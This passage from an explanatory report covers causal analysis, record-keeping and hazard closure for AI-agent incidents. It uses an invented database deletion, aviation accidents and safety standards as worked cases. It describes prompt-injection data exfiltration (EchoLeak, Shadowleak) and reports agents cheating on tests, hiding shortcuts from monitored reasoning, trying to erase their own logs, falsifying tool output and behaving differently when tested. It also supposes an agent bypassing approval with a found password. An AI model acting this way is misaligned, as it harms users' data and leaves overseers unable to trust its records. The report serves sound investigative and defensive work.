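An agent's testimony is still useful for deciding where to look. Suppose the team asks the seventh database agent in the invented company about the 600 records, and it replies that its filter for duplicates had returned an error. The team can search the tool log for that error. If the error isn't there, the explanation is probably wrong. If it is, the team has found a fault worth fixing but hasn't yet shown that the fault led to the deletion. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it ran the command would be better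 evidence, although it too can leave out the real cause. The team should store the agent's reply with the question and the time, separately from the execution trace, so that nobody later mistakes it for a record of the deletion.

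## What missing records do to causal analysis

If the seventh database agent's tool log showed an error from the duplicate filter, the team would have a sequence of events but not yet a cause. To find the cause, the team has to list the possible causes, work out what trace each would have left in the records, and look for those traces.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes the investigator's first step as gathering the data, interpolating what is missing and trying to reconstruct the incident. Investigators have to interpolate when records are incomplete, but a guess about what an agent probably read can easily end up in the report as a finding.

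### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. They sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. System factors stay the same across tasks and include the training data, the training method, the scaffolding and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Contextual factors are specific to a task and include the user's wording, the available tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task, and are the causes closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues use this term only for flaws that show in an agent's outputs or behaviour, so it doesn't imply a human-like mind.

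They divide cognitive errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. In the invented company, the seventh database agent might have overlooked the word "duplicate" in its subtask. It might have noticed the word but counted any two customers with the same surname as duplicates. It might have understood the subtask but chosen a bulk delete when deleting the entries one at a time would have been safer. Or it might have planned sensibly but written the filter wrongly.

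Ezell and colleagues also list which records help to test which group of causes. Applied to the deletion, a shortened version of their list looks like this:

| Records | Causes they help to test | Question about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs | System factors | Did the code drop the condition that limited the command to one customer? |
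| User prompts, outside information, details of the tools | Contextual factors | Did the request, or a note in a customer's file, ask for more than duplicates? |
| Reasoning traces, responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers | All three | Did the agent overlook the condition, misunderstand it or ignore it? |

The list is useful for predicting what investigators will be unable to learn when records are missing. A company that keeps records of its agents' actions but not the scaffolding logs or the prompts has only a little evidence about each group. The list seems too strict, though, in treating the user's prompt as evidence about context only. Inputs probably matter for cognitive errors as well, because nobody can tell whether an agent misread a request without reading the request.

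Even good records don't guarantee that analysts will find the cause, especially for system factors. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had its own training records, but concluded only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might together have contributed to the problem.

### EchoLeak from the outside

The security company Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), an attacker outside the organisation only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, Copilot also processed the email and followed the instructions. Its answer contained an image whose web address encoded the confidential data. The browser sent the data out of the organisation when it requested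 the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

Copilot had a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter for external links and a browser rule against loading content from unapproved sites. The attack evidently got past all three. Ezell and colleagues tested how much of the attack their framework could explain from the public information. They could establish that the scaffolding, a system factor, had failed to catch the malicious input and the harmful output, but not why, because Microsoft hasn't published the design. The contextual factor was the email, though it remains unclear what kind of wording would work. They couldn't tell which of two cognitive errors had occurred. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

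The difference affects the repair. If the model can't tell commands in an email from the user's own, the developer could mark or isolate outside text. If the model recognises the commands and obeys them anyway, marking the text may achieve little. To determine which happened, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the change log for the patch. They would also use these records to judge whether the patch was adequate and how much risk remained.

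*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Microsoft fixed the problem and reported no known attacks on customers. Customers might have struggled to confirm this independently, because at the time Copilot's audit log sometimes omitted the files Copilot had read.

The same paper describes a related attack, Shadowleak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent had access to a user's Gmail account, and a hidden instruction in an email made it collect sensitive data and send it in a request to the attacker's web address. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the provider's service, it could be absent from the logs of the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software, even if those logs were complete. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns that the causal trail may extend outside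 the systems of the company that deployed the agent.

### Two causes with the same outputs

The value of a missing record can be put in numbers. Suppose the invented company has narrowed the causes of the deletion to two. Either someone planted an instruction in a customer's file, or the clerk's request was ambiguous and the agents interpreted it too broadly. The team has the agents' outputs, which consist of the delete command and a message that the job is complete. The same rule applies as for the approval file:

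odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(record | planted instruction) / P(record | ambiguous request)

Both causes would have produced these outputs with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the team started with even odds, the odds stay even however long it studies the outputs.

Now suppose the company also kept an input log of everything the agents read. If a planted instruction caused the deletion, the team has a 95% chance of finding it there. If the ambiguous request was the cause, the team still has a 5% chance of finding a planted instruction, because the agents could have read one that had no effect. These numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to estimate them.

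| What the team has | Ratio | Odds of a planted instruction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Complete input log, instruction found | 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Complete input log, nothing found | 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Half of the input log, nothing found | 0.525 / 0.975 ≈ 0.54 | 0.54 to 1 | 35% |

The last row assumes that, under either cause, an instruction in the full log is equally likely to be in the surviving half or the lost half. The chance of finding it then falls from 95% to 47.5% if it caused the deletion, and from 5% to 2.5% if it didn't. The ratio between the two chances is still 19, so finding the instruction in a partial log can be as strong evidence as finding it in a complete one. Partial records are much worse at ruling causes out than at confirming them, because a team that doesn't find an instruction is left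 with a 35% chance that someone attacked the company, compared with 5% for a complete log.

Outputs that fit both causes equally well also leave the team's initial beliefs unchanged. A security specialist might start at 4 to 1 in favour of an attack, and a manager who has seen many vague requests might start at 4 to 1 against. After reading the outputs, they would disagree as much as before, and each could write a confident report. If they could also read the planted instruction, the specialist would be 99% sure of an attack and the manager 83% sure.

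### Removing fields from 220 failed runs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this effect in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They built a benchmark called TraceElephant for failure attribution, which means finding the component and the step at which a failed task went wrong. They ran three agent systems on public sets of research and programming tasks and intercepted all traffic between each system and its language model. Of 380 runs, 220 failed, and three specialists identified the responsible component and the decisive step in each failure.

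The decisive step is the earliest one after which failure was inevitable, which may come later than the first mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent is supposed to check facts, the run is still recoverable until the second agent misses the error, so the second agent is responsible. By this rule, a misreading by the seventh database agent might not be the decisive step in the deletion. If the approval process worked as the hazard log describes, the decisive step would be the approval, and an investigator would need a record of who was supposed to check what.

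Chen and colleagues gave the traces to automated methods, then removed fields and measured how much worse the methods performed. Their best method for reading a finished trace uses an agent that moves around the trace and chooses which steps to open. The metadata in the results below include the task instruction, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

| Fields available | Responsible component found | Decisive step found |
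|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without inputs and metadata | 54% | 17% |

The paper's abstract reports that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is the relative gain in finding the decisive step, where accuracy rises from 17% to 30%, or 13 percentage points. The relative gain in finding the component is 22%. Elsewhere the paper describes the 76% and 22% as drops in accuracy, but relative to accuracy with the full trace, the drops are about 43% and 18%.

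Even with the full trace and either the correct answer to each task or the software test results, the method got the decisive step wrong in 70% of runs. Without the answers or test results, it found the component in 59% of runs and the step in 26%. Early mistakes were particularly hard to find in Magentic-One, which has a central coordinator, like the invented company's system. The method identified 52% of decisive steps in the last third of a Magentic-One run but only 8% in the first third, probably because a bad plan does no visible harm until another agent acts on it.

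These tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by default, so newer models would probably score higher. Removing inputs may still lower their scores, because they cannot read text that was not saved. The results also come from failed benchmark tasks, and a real incident involving an attacker might look different.

An earlier benchmark, Who&When, records only the agents' outputs for its 184 failures. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of these failures, or about 39, from outputs alone. In one case, they reran the original system to restore the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared.

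### Running the task again

An investigator who suspects a particular step can change it and run the task again. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that picked up to three suspect steps, replayed the task to each one, altered the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked the next three steps for improvement. This raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 30% to 33%, and in identifying the component from 66% to 67%.

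The gain is small partly because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because random variation and tool noise made the effect of the change harder to see in longer replays. They also found that many tasks would have failed anyway because of the system's design. A successful replay is therefore evidence that the step contributed to the failure, but not that correcting it would have made the task succeed.

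The invented company could learn more by replaying the deletion many times. Suppose the agent deletes all 600 records in 14 of 20 runs with the planted instruction in its input, and in 1 of 20 runs without it. This would be good evidence that the instruction can cause such a deletion. But because the agent also deleted everything in one run without the instruction, the team still couldn't be certain what caused the deletion at 10:42.

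More logging wouldn't remove this uncertainty, but too little logging can make the experiment impossible. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the complete inputs, the exact model version, settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are), and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. For the deletion, those records include a copy of the customer table from before 10:42. If the agents had run on the version of OpenClaw that didn't save the model's assembled input, the team would have to guess at the text it was replaying. The team should also use an isolated database, since the agents' credentials worked on the live one.

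### What a reasoning trace adds

A reasoning trace could make many replays unnecessary. If the seventh agent wrote "the note in this file says to clear the whole table" just before clearing it, the planted instruction would become by far the more likely cause. Ezell and colleagues give a real example from an evaluation of one of OpenAI's agents, whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

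*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* uses two imaginary runs of an agent that diagnoses database faults to show why saved states don't reveal an agent's reasons. In both runs, the agent checks the listener, the program that accepts connections to the database. It does so in the first run because it is checking each layer of the infrastructure in turn, and in the second because it noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message. The calls and results are identical, so an investigator can't tell the runs apart unless the model happened to write down its reason.

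The paper assumes that the investigator has the full text of the model's responses, and accepts that someone could often extract a reason from it. Its only objection is that this would not produce faithful, consistent records that an organisation could compare across thousands of runs. A team explaining a single deletion can manage without a consistent format, as long as the application saved the text.

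The paper proposes an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent states at each step why it chose the action, what it concluded from the result and how that affects its plan. The paper acknowledges that these statements may be rationalisations, so it also records the tool calls separately and compares them with the statements. The comparison can catch an agent that reports searching in Montreal when its tool call specified Ashburn, but not one that gives a false reason for an action it did take. An Agent Execution Record therefore makes reasons easier to find and compare without making them much more reliable. The paper's evidence is preliminary.

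Training can also make reasoning traces less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. An investigator who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

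In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages don't apply directly to Gemini or to other companies' agents. But Ezell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2025) also found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

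Google's percentages can be used to estimate how much a trace that mentions no shortcut lowers the probability that the agent took one. Suppose a team starts with a probability of 50%, and the agent never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If the agent leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, the probability that it took one falls to 0.112 / 1.112 ≈ 10%. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the probability falls only to 0.364 / 1.364 ≈ 27%. The trace would be the same in both cases, and a company that buys access to a model may have no way of knowing which percentage is closer to the truth.

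Reasoning traces are therefore much better at supporting a cause than at ruling one out. Investigators should keep them, but a team that can add only one more record should probably choose the complete inputs. Chen and colleagues also consider missing inputs a more important gap in Who&When than missing reasoning text. Inputs come from outside the model, so training the model can't distort them. An agent can still put false text into its own input by falsifying a tool's output, as some agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

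### Experts who disagree about the decisive step

Competent people can read the same trace and blame different steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that hired three specialists whose experience in AI ranged from five to more than ten years. Each specialist read the same 289 logs, marked every step that contributed to a failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

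All three specialists agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two marked another 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Disagreement between some pairs of specialists reached about 60%. To explain this, In and colleagues give an example in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to begin by writing code. A more detailed log wouldn't settle this, because the analysts agree about what happened and disagree about what the agents should have done.

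In and colleagues probably overstate how much of the disagreement is unavoidable. They deliberately gave the specialists no guidance on what to count as a failure and let them mark any number of steps. Chen and colleagues used a written definition and asked for one decisive step per run. Before any discussion, their specialists' agreement was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for components, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies measured agreement differently, but a shared definition evidently helps. In and colleagues also describe their logs as sequences of agents' actions. If the logs left out the inputs, missing records may have caused some of the disagreement.

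Disagreement also affects how to read the low scores for automated methods, because a benchmark that accepts only one step when several are reasonable will mark some good answers wrong. This criticism of Who&When comes from In and colleagues, and it probably applies to some extent to TraceElephant. When In and colleagues ran several models three times each and compared the combined rankings of suspect steps with the specialists', all the models did better than chance.

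The invented company should write down its standard before deciding which agent was at fault. If its rule is that an agent must count the matching rows before any deletion, then skipping the count is a failure, whatever an analyst thinks of the agent's general approach. Without such a rule, one analyst could blame the coordinating agent for giving a vague subtask, and another could blame the database agent for not asking about it. Both could be right, in which case the company would have two faults to fix.

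### Causes in supervision and organisation

Safety engineers have long distrusted explanations that trace an accident to a single decisive step. CAST, the accident analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed as the companion to System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats an accident as a failure of the whole arrangement of controls that should have prevented it, and doesn't look for such a step. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns of "root cause seduction", in which investigators settle on an operator's error or a technical fault, fix it, and then see the same accident happen again.

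The analyst starts with the physical events and works upwards through everyone and everything that had some control over them. For each controller, the analyst asks what it was responsible for, which of its actions were unsafe, what context it acted in, and what was wrong with its model of the situation. The aim is to understand why an action made sense at the time, which a list of things people should have done doesn't explain.

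MIT's main example is Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, analyzed the crash. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short, believing they were on runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, and an investigation could have stopped at pilot error.

Nelson also found that construction had changed the taxi route, but the crew's chart still showed the old one. The airport had faxed a notice to Comair, whose internal process left it out of the crew's flight papers. The one controller on duty was handling both the tower and the radar, was short of sleep, and didn't check where the aircraft had gone. The controller's managers had given only verbal guidance that two people should do this work, and hadn't confirmed that anyone was following it. The airport assumed that pilots would report any confusion, but hadn't set up a channel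 for them to do so.

No flight recorder could have contained most of this. The evidence was in charts, notices, staffing rules and the recollections of people in several organisations. The same is true of an AI agent's execution trace, which covers only the lowest levels of control. Applied to the deletion, CAST might produce the following possible findings:

| Controller | Unsafe action | Why it may have made sense | Record that could confirm it |
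|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh database agent | Deleted 600 records | Its subtask didn't limit the command to one customer | Input log |
| Coordinating agent | Sent a subtask without the limit | The clerk's request was ambiguous | The original request and the subtask |
| Database administrator | Gave the agents credentials for the live database | A developer asked for them to fix an urgent fault | Access requests and change log |
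| Safety team | Didn't notice the new credentials | Nobody had told the team about the change | Notifications and test reports |
| Management | Let the agents run while the hazard was still open | A customer was waiting for the service | Minutes, emails and the decision to launch |

Incomplete records can bias a causal analysis towards whoever left the most evidence. If the company has detailed traces of its agents but no minutes from the launch meeting, the report will probably discuss the prompts at length and barely mention management. Conversely, without an input log, investigators may blame "poor oversight" in general terms because they can't establish what the agents read. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers press for incident reports that go beyond the technical failure, and cites aviation, where investigators almost always examine the organisational decisions behind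 a failure.

If a company has already carried out a System-Theoretic Process Analysis, investigators can reuse its model of who controls what for CAST. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that both methods use the same type of model. Investigators can also use the model to list the records they need to request before anyone deletes them.

CAST avoids the question of blame, which may seem to conflict with recording which agent acted and on whose authority. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of agents' actions, argues that one record can serve both a blame-free analysis and a separate decision about who is liable. That is plausible for tool calls, which software logs the same way whatever the purpose. It is less convincing for people's explanations, because an administrator who expects a lawsuit may say much less about why the agents received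 live credentials. The company may therefore do better to collect these explanations under rules that limit their use in disciplinary cases, and to use the logs to establish who did what.

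## How missing records block the closing of a hazard

Suppose the invented company finishes its investigation and restarts the agents with both mitigations repaired. The agents' own credentials now work only on the test database. To delete live records, an agent sends the command to a separate deletion tool, which holds a live credential and should run the command only after a human approves it.

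The hazard log still lists the unauthorised deletion of live records as an open hazard. To close the entry, the safety team needs evidence that the repaired mitigations prevent such deletions, and most of that evidence is records of what the agents, the tool and the approvers did. If some of those records are missing, the team may not be able to close the entry, even if nothing has gone wrong since the restart.

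### Closure rules in three standards

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, is a standard for managing hazards. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amendment of 27 September 2023 as the current version. DeLuca's 2024 slides connect that amendment with a programme to reduce civilian harm, so the 2012 rules on tracking hazards probably still apply. A working group was due to recommend whether to revise the standard, replace parts of it or cancel it in favour of a non-government one.

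Under the standard, a hazard's record must include the accidents it could cause, the assessed risks, the mitigations the developer considered and chose, the hazard's status, evidence that the risk has fallen, and any decision to accept the remaining risk. A contract can require more fields, including the software release to which each mitigation applies, the people responsible, and a history of every change to the record.

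The developer must verify that each chosen mitigation is in place and validate that it is effective. A mitigation can pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, the invented company's approval screen might work as designed while busy approvers click "yes" without reading the command.

An authority must also accept the remaining risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. For the top two of the four risk levels, a representative of the users must agree too. The record gives the authority's title and organisation, the date, and the location of the signed document.

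The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, ASEMS, keeps a hazard open until the team has confirmed every mitigation. The team must also argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a common test in British safety law. ALARP means roughly that reducing the risk further would take far more money, time or effort than the reduction is worth. The argument is provisional until the mitigations are complete, and a formal closure must refer to the evidence. Equipment shouldn't go into service with risks that nobody has declared ALARP. In exceptional cases, the military can declare a risk ALARP while mitigations are outstanding, but only under strict guidelines.

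Two standards cover health software in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and maintain safety documentation, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires a log that follows each hazard from detection to monitoring, with timestamps or version control. The *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers common formats for exchanging health data, is a published example. The clinical safety officer must review and approve each version.

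| | US Department of Defense | UK Ministry of Defence | NHS England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Verification that each mitigation is in place, and validation that it works | Confirmation that every mitigation is complete, with a reference to the evidence | A traceable history of each hazard, its mitigation and its monitoring |
| Who decides | An authority accepts the risk, with the users' agreement if it is serious or high | The log's administrator closes the entry, and a safety committee reviews the log | For UK Core, the clinical safety officer approves each version of the log |
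| What prompts a fresh look | A higher risk than previously assessed, or a change to the software, users or mission | An incident, a design change or new information about a known hazard | For UK Core, new hazards and changes to their mitigations |

In all three systems, closure is therefore provisional. The U.S. Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex is strict about this. Its commander must approve high risks, staff review each one every year, and someone has to accept it again whenever the system changes. If the invented company adopted this rule, a new version of the agents' model would presumably count as a change. Some developers release several versions a year, so an acceptance might last only a few months.

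The NHS standards first appeared in 2009. NHS England is reviewing the current versions, which date from 2018, and its *Clinical Risk Management* lists 11 September 2026 as the end of the consultation. In 2025, NHS England held eleven focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups identified AI governance as a gap, and they also wanted stronger monitoring after a product goes into use. These are serious weaknesses for agents, because a team can learn only so much about an agent before it is deployed.

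### In place, working and still in force

A decision to close a hazard combines three claims about each mitigation: it is in place, it works, and it will stay in force. The first two correspond to verification and validation in the American standard, and the last to its rules for managing risk over a system's life. Each claim needs different records:

| Claim | Human approval of live deletions | Restricted credentials |
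|---|---|---|
| It is in place | The deletion tool's code and settings, with proof that this version is running | A list of every credential the agents can reach and what each one permits |
| It works | A link between each deletion and its specific approval; refusals of bad requests | Failed attempts by agents to log in to the live database |
| It stays in force | Changes to the tool, the model and the list of approvers | Changes to permissions, and every newly created credential |

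The link between a deletion and its approval has to be specific. Suppose the approval file shows that a manager approved "remove duplicates for customer 4417" at 10:40, and the database's account log shows a deletion of 600 rows at 10:42. A check based only on timing would match the two. A specific check would compare the approved command with the one that ran and reject the match because of the number of rows. It would also reject the match if the agents had already used that approval for another deletion.

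Approvers who agree to everything will approve harmful deletions too, so a matching approval for every deletion does not show that the deletions were safe. The team also needs to know how often approvers refuse requests they should refuse. It could measure this by adding some bad requests to the queue and counting the refusals.

Similarly, if the account log shows no attempts by agents to enter the live database, the restriction on their credentials may never have been tested. An engineer can test it by trying to log in with those credentials, but this covers only the credentials on the engineer's list. The PocketOS agent used a token from a file that nobody had thought of as part of its access.

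The claim that a mitigation will stay in force is the hardest to support, because later work can undo a mitigation the team has checked. If a database administrator gives the agents a live credential to fix an urgent fault and doesn't record the change, the hazard log will still describe the credentials as restricted.

### The missing removal record for a Boeing door plug

Undocumented work of this kind led to an aircraft accident on 5 January 2024. An Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing through about 14,830 feet, shortly after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a door plug separated from the fuselage. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people received minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

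The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from moving upwards. The plug had shifted by fractions of an inch on earlier flights, and a routine check before take-off couldn't have revealed this movement.

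Boeing's staff had opened the plug in the factory to reach rivets that needed repair. Boeing had already accepted the plug's installation, so its procedures required anyone who disturbed it to create a removal record listing the work and the inspections needed to return the plug to its accepted condition. Nobody created one. Somebody later closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector checked it because there was no removal record to trigger an inspection.

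The same omission left the work both unrecorded and unchecked. Boeing had a second procedure, for documenting work that staff had postponed because of the rivet repair, but staff didn't apply it correctly either. It might have given someone another chance to notice the missing bolts.

Michigan Public (2025) reports that investigators still didn't know who had put the plug back without its bolts seventeen months after the accident. No employee claimed to know who had opened it. Investigators never found the bolts, any one of which could have prevented the accident.

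The NTSB was able to treat the missing removal record as a finding in its own right because Boeing's procedure required a record and the rivet repair showed that someone had opened the plug. In its report, the NTSB named as the probable cause Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that staff needed to follow the procedure, which it could establish without identifying anyone. The instructions for removing parts had caused compliance problems for at least ten years, and Boeing's attempts to correct them had failed. The NTSB press release *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* adds that Boeing reserved such work for specific technicians, none of whom was on duty when the plug was closed.

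The investigators took a similar approach to the missing cockpit audio. The recorder kept only two hours, so newer sound had overwritten it. They listed other investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio and repeated a call for 25-hour recorders.

The invented company can use the same reasoning. If its rules require an approval record for each live deletion, and the database's account log shows a deletion that has no such record, the team has found a failure of the approval process, whoever was responsible. Without that rule, the team would know only that some information was missing.

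An unmatched deletion may still have been authorised. A manager could have approved it in a conversation that nobody wrote down, just as a Boeing worker could have opened a plug without a removal record and then put all four bolts back. The safety team therefore has to decide how much doubt the unmatched deletions should cause.

### What 10,000 clean deletions prove

Suppose the team checks N deletions after the restart and finds a specific, valid approval for every one. If each deletion independently has a probability p of being unauthorised, the probability of N deletions without a violation is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

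(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For N = 10,000, the bound is 0.0003, or 3 unauthorised deletions in every 10,000. If the true rate were higher than that, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing none.

By the same rule, a small test of the approvers proves little. If the team adds 60 bad requests to the queue and the approvers refuse them all, the upper bound on the share of bad requests they would approve is still 3/60, or 5%.

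Now suppose that the team can't check a fraction u of all deletions, either because there is no record or because nobody can connect the record to an approval. The overall rate of violations is then a weighted average:

overall rate = (1 − u) × rate among checked deletions + u × rate among unchecked deletions

The rate among checked deletions is at most about 3/N. If the team assumes nothing about the others, all of them could be violations, so their rate could be as high as 1. The bound on the overall rate becomes approximately:

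3/N + u

With 10,000 checked deletions and u = 0.02, the team can't check about 204 others. The bound rises almost 68-fold, from 0.0003 to 0.0203.

| Deletions checked (N) | Share unchecked (u) | Most violations per 10,000 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 203 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 200 |

Watching the agents for ten times as long barely improves the bound when 2% of deletions are unchecked, because the bound cannot fall below u, which is 2% here. A thousand deletions with complete records are better evidence than 100,000 with 2% missing. If the company wants to show that there are at most 10 violations per 10,000 deletions, and has checked 10,000, it can leave at most 7 in 10,000 unchecked.

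The team can calculate u only if it knows how many deletions there were. Here, the database's account log provides the total, which the team can compare with the number of matched approvals. If the count came only from the agents' own traces, a deletion missing from those traces would also be missing from the total, and the team couldn't give any bound.

The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the deletions are independent. If 10,000 deletions came from 100 large tasks, and one misread instruction would affect a whole task, the evidence may be closer to 100 observations than to 10,000. The bound would then be about 3% even with complete records. Deletions made before a model update are also weaker evidence about the new version, because they show how the previous version behaved.

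The Department of Defense is sceptical of such figures for software. In its standard, it generally prefers representative data on how often a hazard occurs to a qualitative judgement, but warns that nobody can derive the probability that a software function will fail from historical data. For software, it instead considers how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, and prescribes more analysis and testing as these increase. A safety team should therefore treat 3/N + u as a limit on what its operating records can show, and needs more than a low figure to close the hazard, though a high figure is a good reason to keep it open.

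### Gaps that an agent can influence

If records go missing at random, an unauthorised deletion is no more likely than any other to go unrecorded. The worst case, in which all 204 unchecked deletions were unauthorised although none of the other 10,000 was, is then unrealistic. Losing 2% of 10,000 records at random leaves 9,800, which raises the bound only from 0.000300 to 0.000306.

There is also a middle position. Suppose the team is willing to assume that violations are at most k times as common among unchecked deletions as among checked ones. The bound is then:

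(3/N) × (1 − u + k × u)

With N = 10,000 and u = 0.02, this gives about 3.5 violations per 10,000 deletions if k is 10, and about 9 if k is 100. Both are far below 203, so even a cautious assumption about the gaps can greatly reduce the figure. But the team has to justify the assumption, and the justification depends on what causes the gaps.

Suppose a power cut that no agent could have caused stopped the logging server from 02:00 to 02:20. If no agent could detect the power cut either, the deletions in those twenty minutes were probably much like those at other times. The team could reasonably treat the gap as random after checking that no unusual task was running.

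The team can't presume that the deletions it has checked are a guide to the unchecked ones when an agent can influence whether a record exists. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents tried to trigger container resets that would wipe the incriminating parts of their history. If such an attempt succeeds, the missing records are mostly those of violations, and the agent has in effect chosen which deletions the team can check.

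This can happen even when an agent isn't trying to hide anything. For example, if the deletion tool rejects a command because of a formatting error, the agent might find a live password in an old script and run the command directly. That would bypass both the approval and the tool's log, just as the undocumented opening of the door plug bypassed both the removal record and the inspection. Very large deletions might also crash the tool before it writes its log entry. In both cases, the most dangerous actions are the most likely to leave no record.

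The team can look for such a pattern by comparing the unmatched deletions in the account log with the matched ones. If the unmatched deletions involve more rows, come mainly from one agent or cluster around failed tool calls, the gaps are not random. If the two groups look similar, that is some support for a low value of k, but they could still differ in ways the account log doesn't record.

### Why tests can't replace operating records

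The company could avoid gaps by testing the agents on a copy of the database, where it can record everything. If the agents carried out 10,000 deletions there without a violation, u would be zero and the bound would be 0.0003. But this bound applies to live work only if the agents behave as they did in the test.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 give a reason to doubt that they would. cheema (2026) discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier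 Claude models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

The figure comes from one developer's tests and depends on the judge's reading of internal states, so it doesn't show how the invented company's agents would behave. But if awareness of a test affects an agent's choices, a clean test record is weaker evidence about live work, and the records of live work matter more. Those records may also become harder to use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. It relates this both to catching harmful actions in time and to working out what happened after an incident.

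Spaceflight engineers already rely on operating records for similar reasons, since ground tests can't reproduce a whole flight. Aerospace Corporation's *System Safety*, a checklist for space missions, includes a post-flight analysis to verify that the hazard mitigations worked and to look for new hazards.

Relying on tests is riskier for some mitigations than for others. If an agent has to decide to ask for approval, a test in which it always asks may be misleading. A database that rejects the agent's credentials will do so whatever the agent has inferred about its situation, and an engineer can check this without running a model. The American standard ranks mitigations by effectiveness, with design changes at the top and procedures and training at the bottom. Instructing an agent to ask first seems closer to the bottom.

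The drawback of operating records is that the company has to run the agents on live data to get them. The standard lets it do this gradually, because an authority can accept an "event risk", the risk of using a particular configuration during a test or other limited event. The invented company could ask its authority to accept the risk of a trial with 3,000 deletions, each limited to ten rows and preceded by a backup. If the records were complete and showed no violations, the bound would be 10 per 10,000.

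### Options for a mitigation that nobody can verify

Suppose the company now has its 10,000 matched deletions and the 204 unmatched ones. The safety team can keep the hazard open, close it with a stated assumption, restrict the agents, or ask an authority to accept the risk. The entry in the hazard log might read as follows in each case:

| Choice | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Keep it open | Open. 204 of 10,204 deletions have no matching approval. Developers to explain the gap by 15 January |
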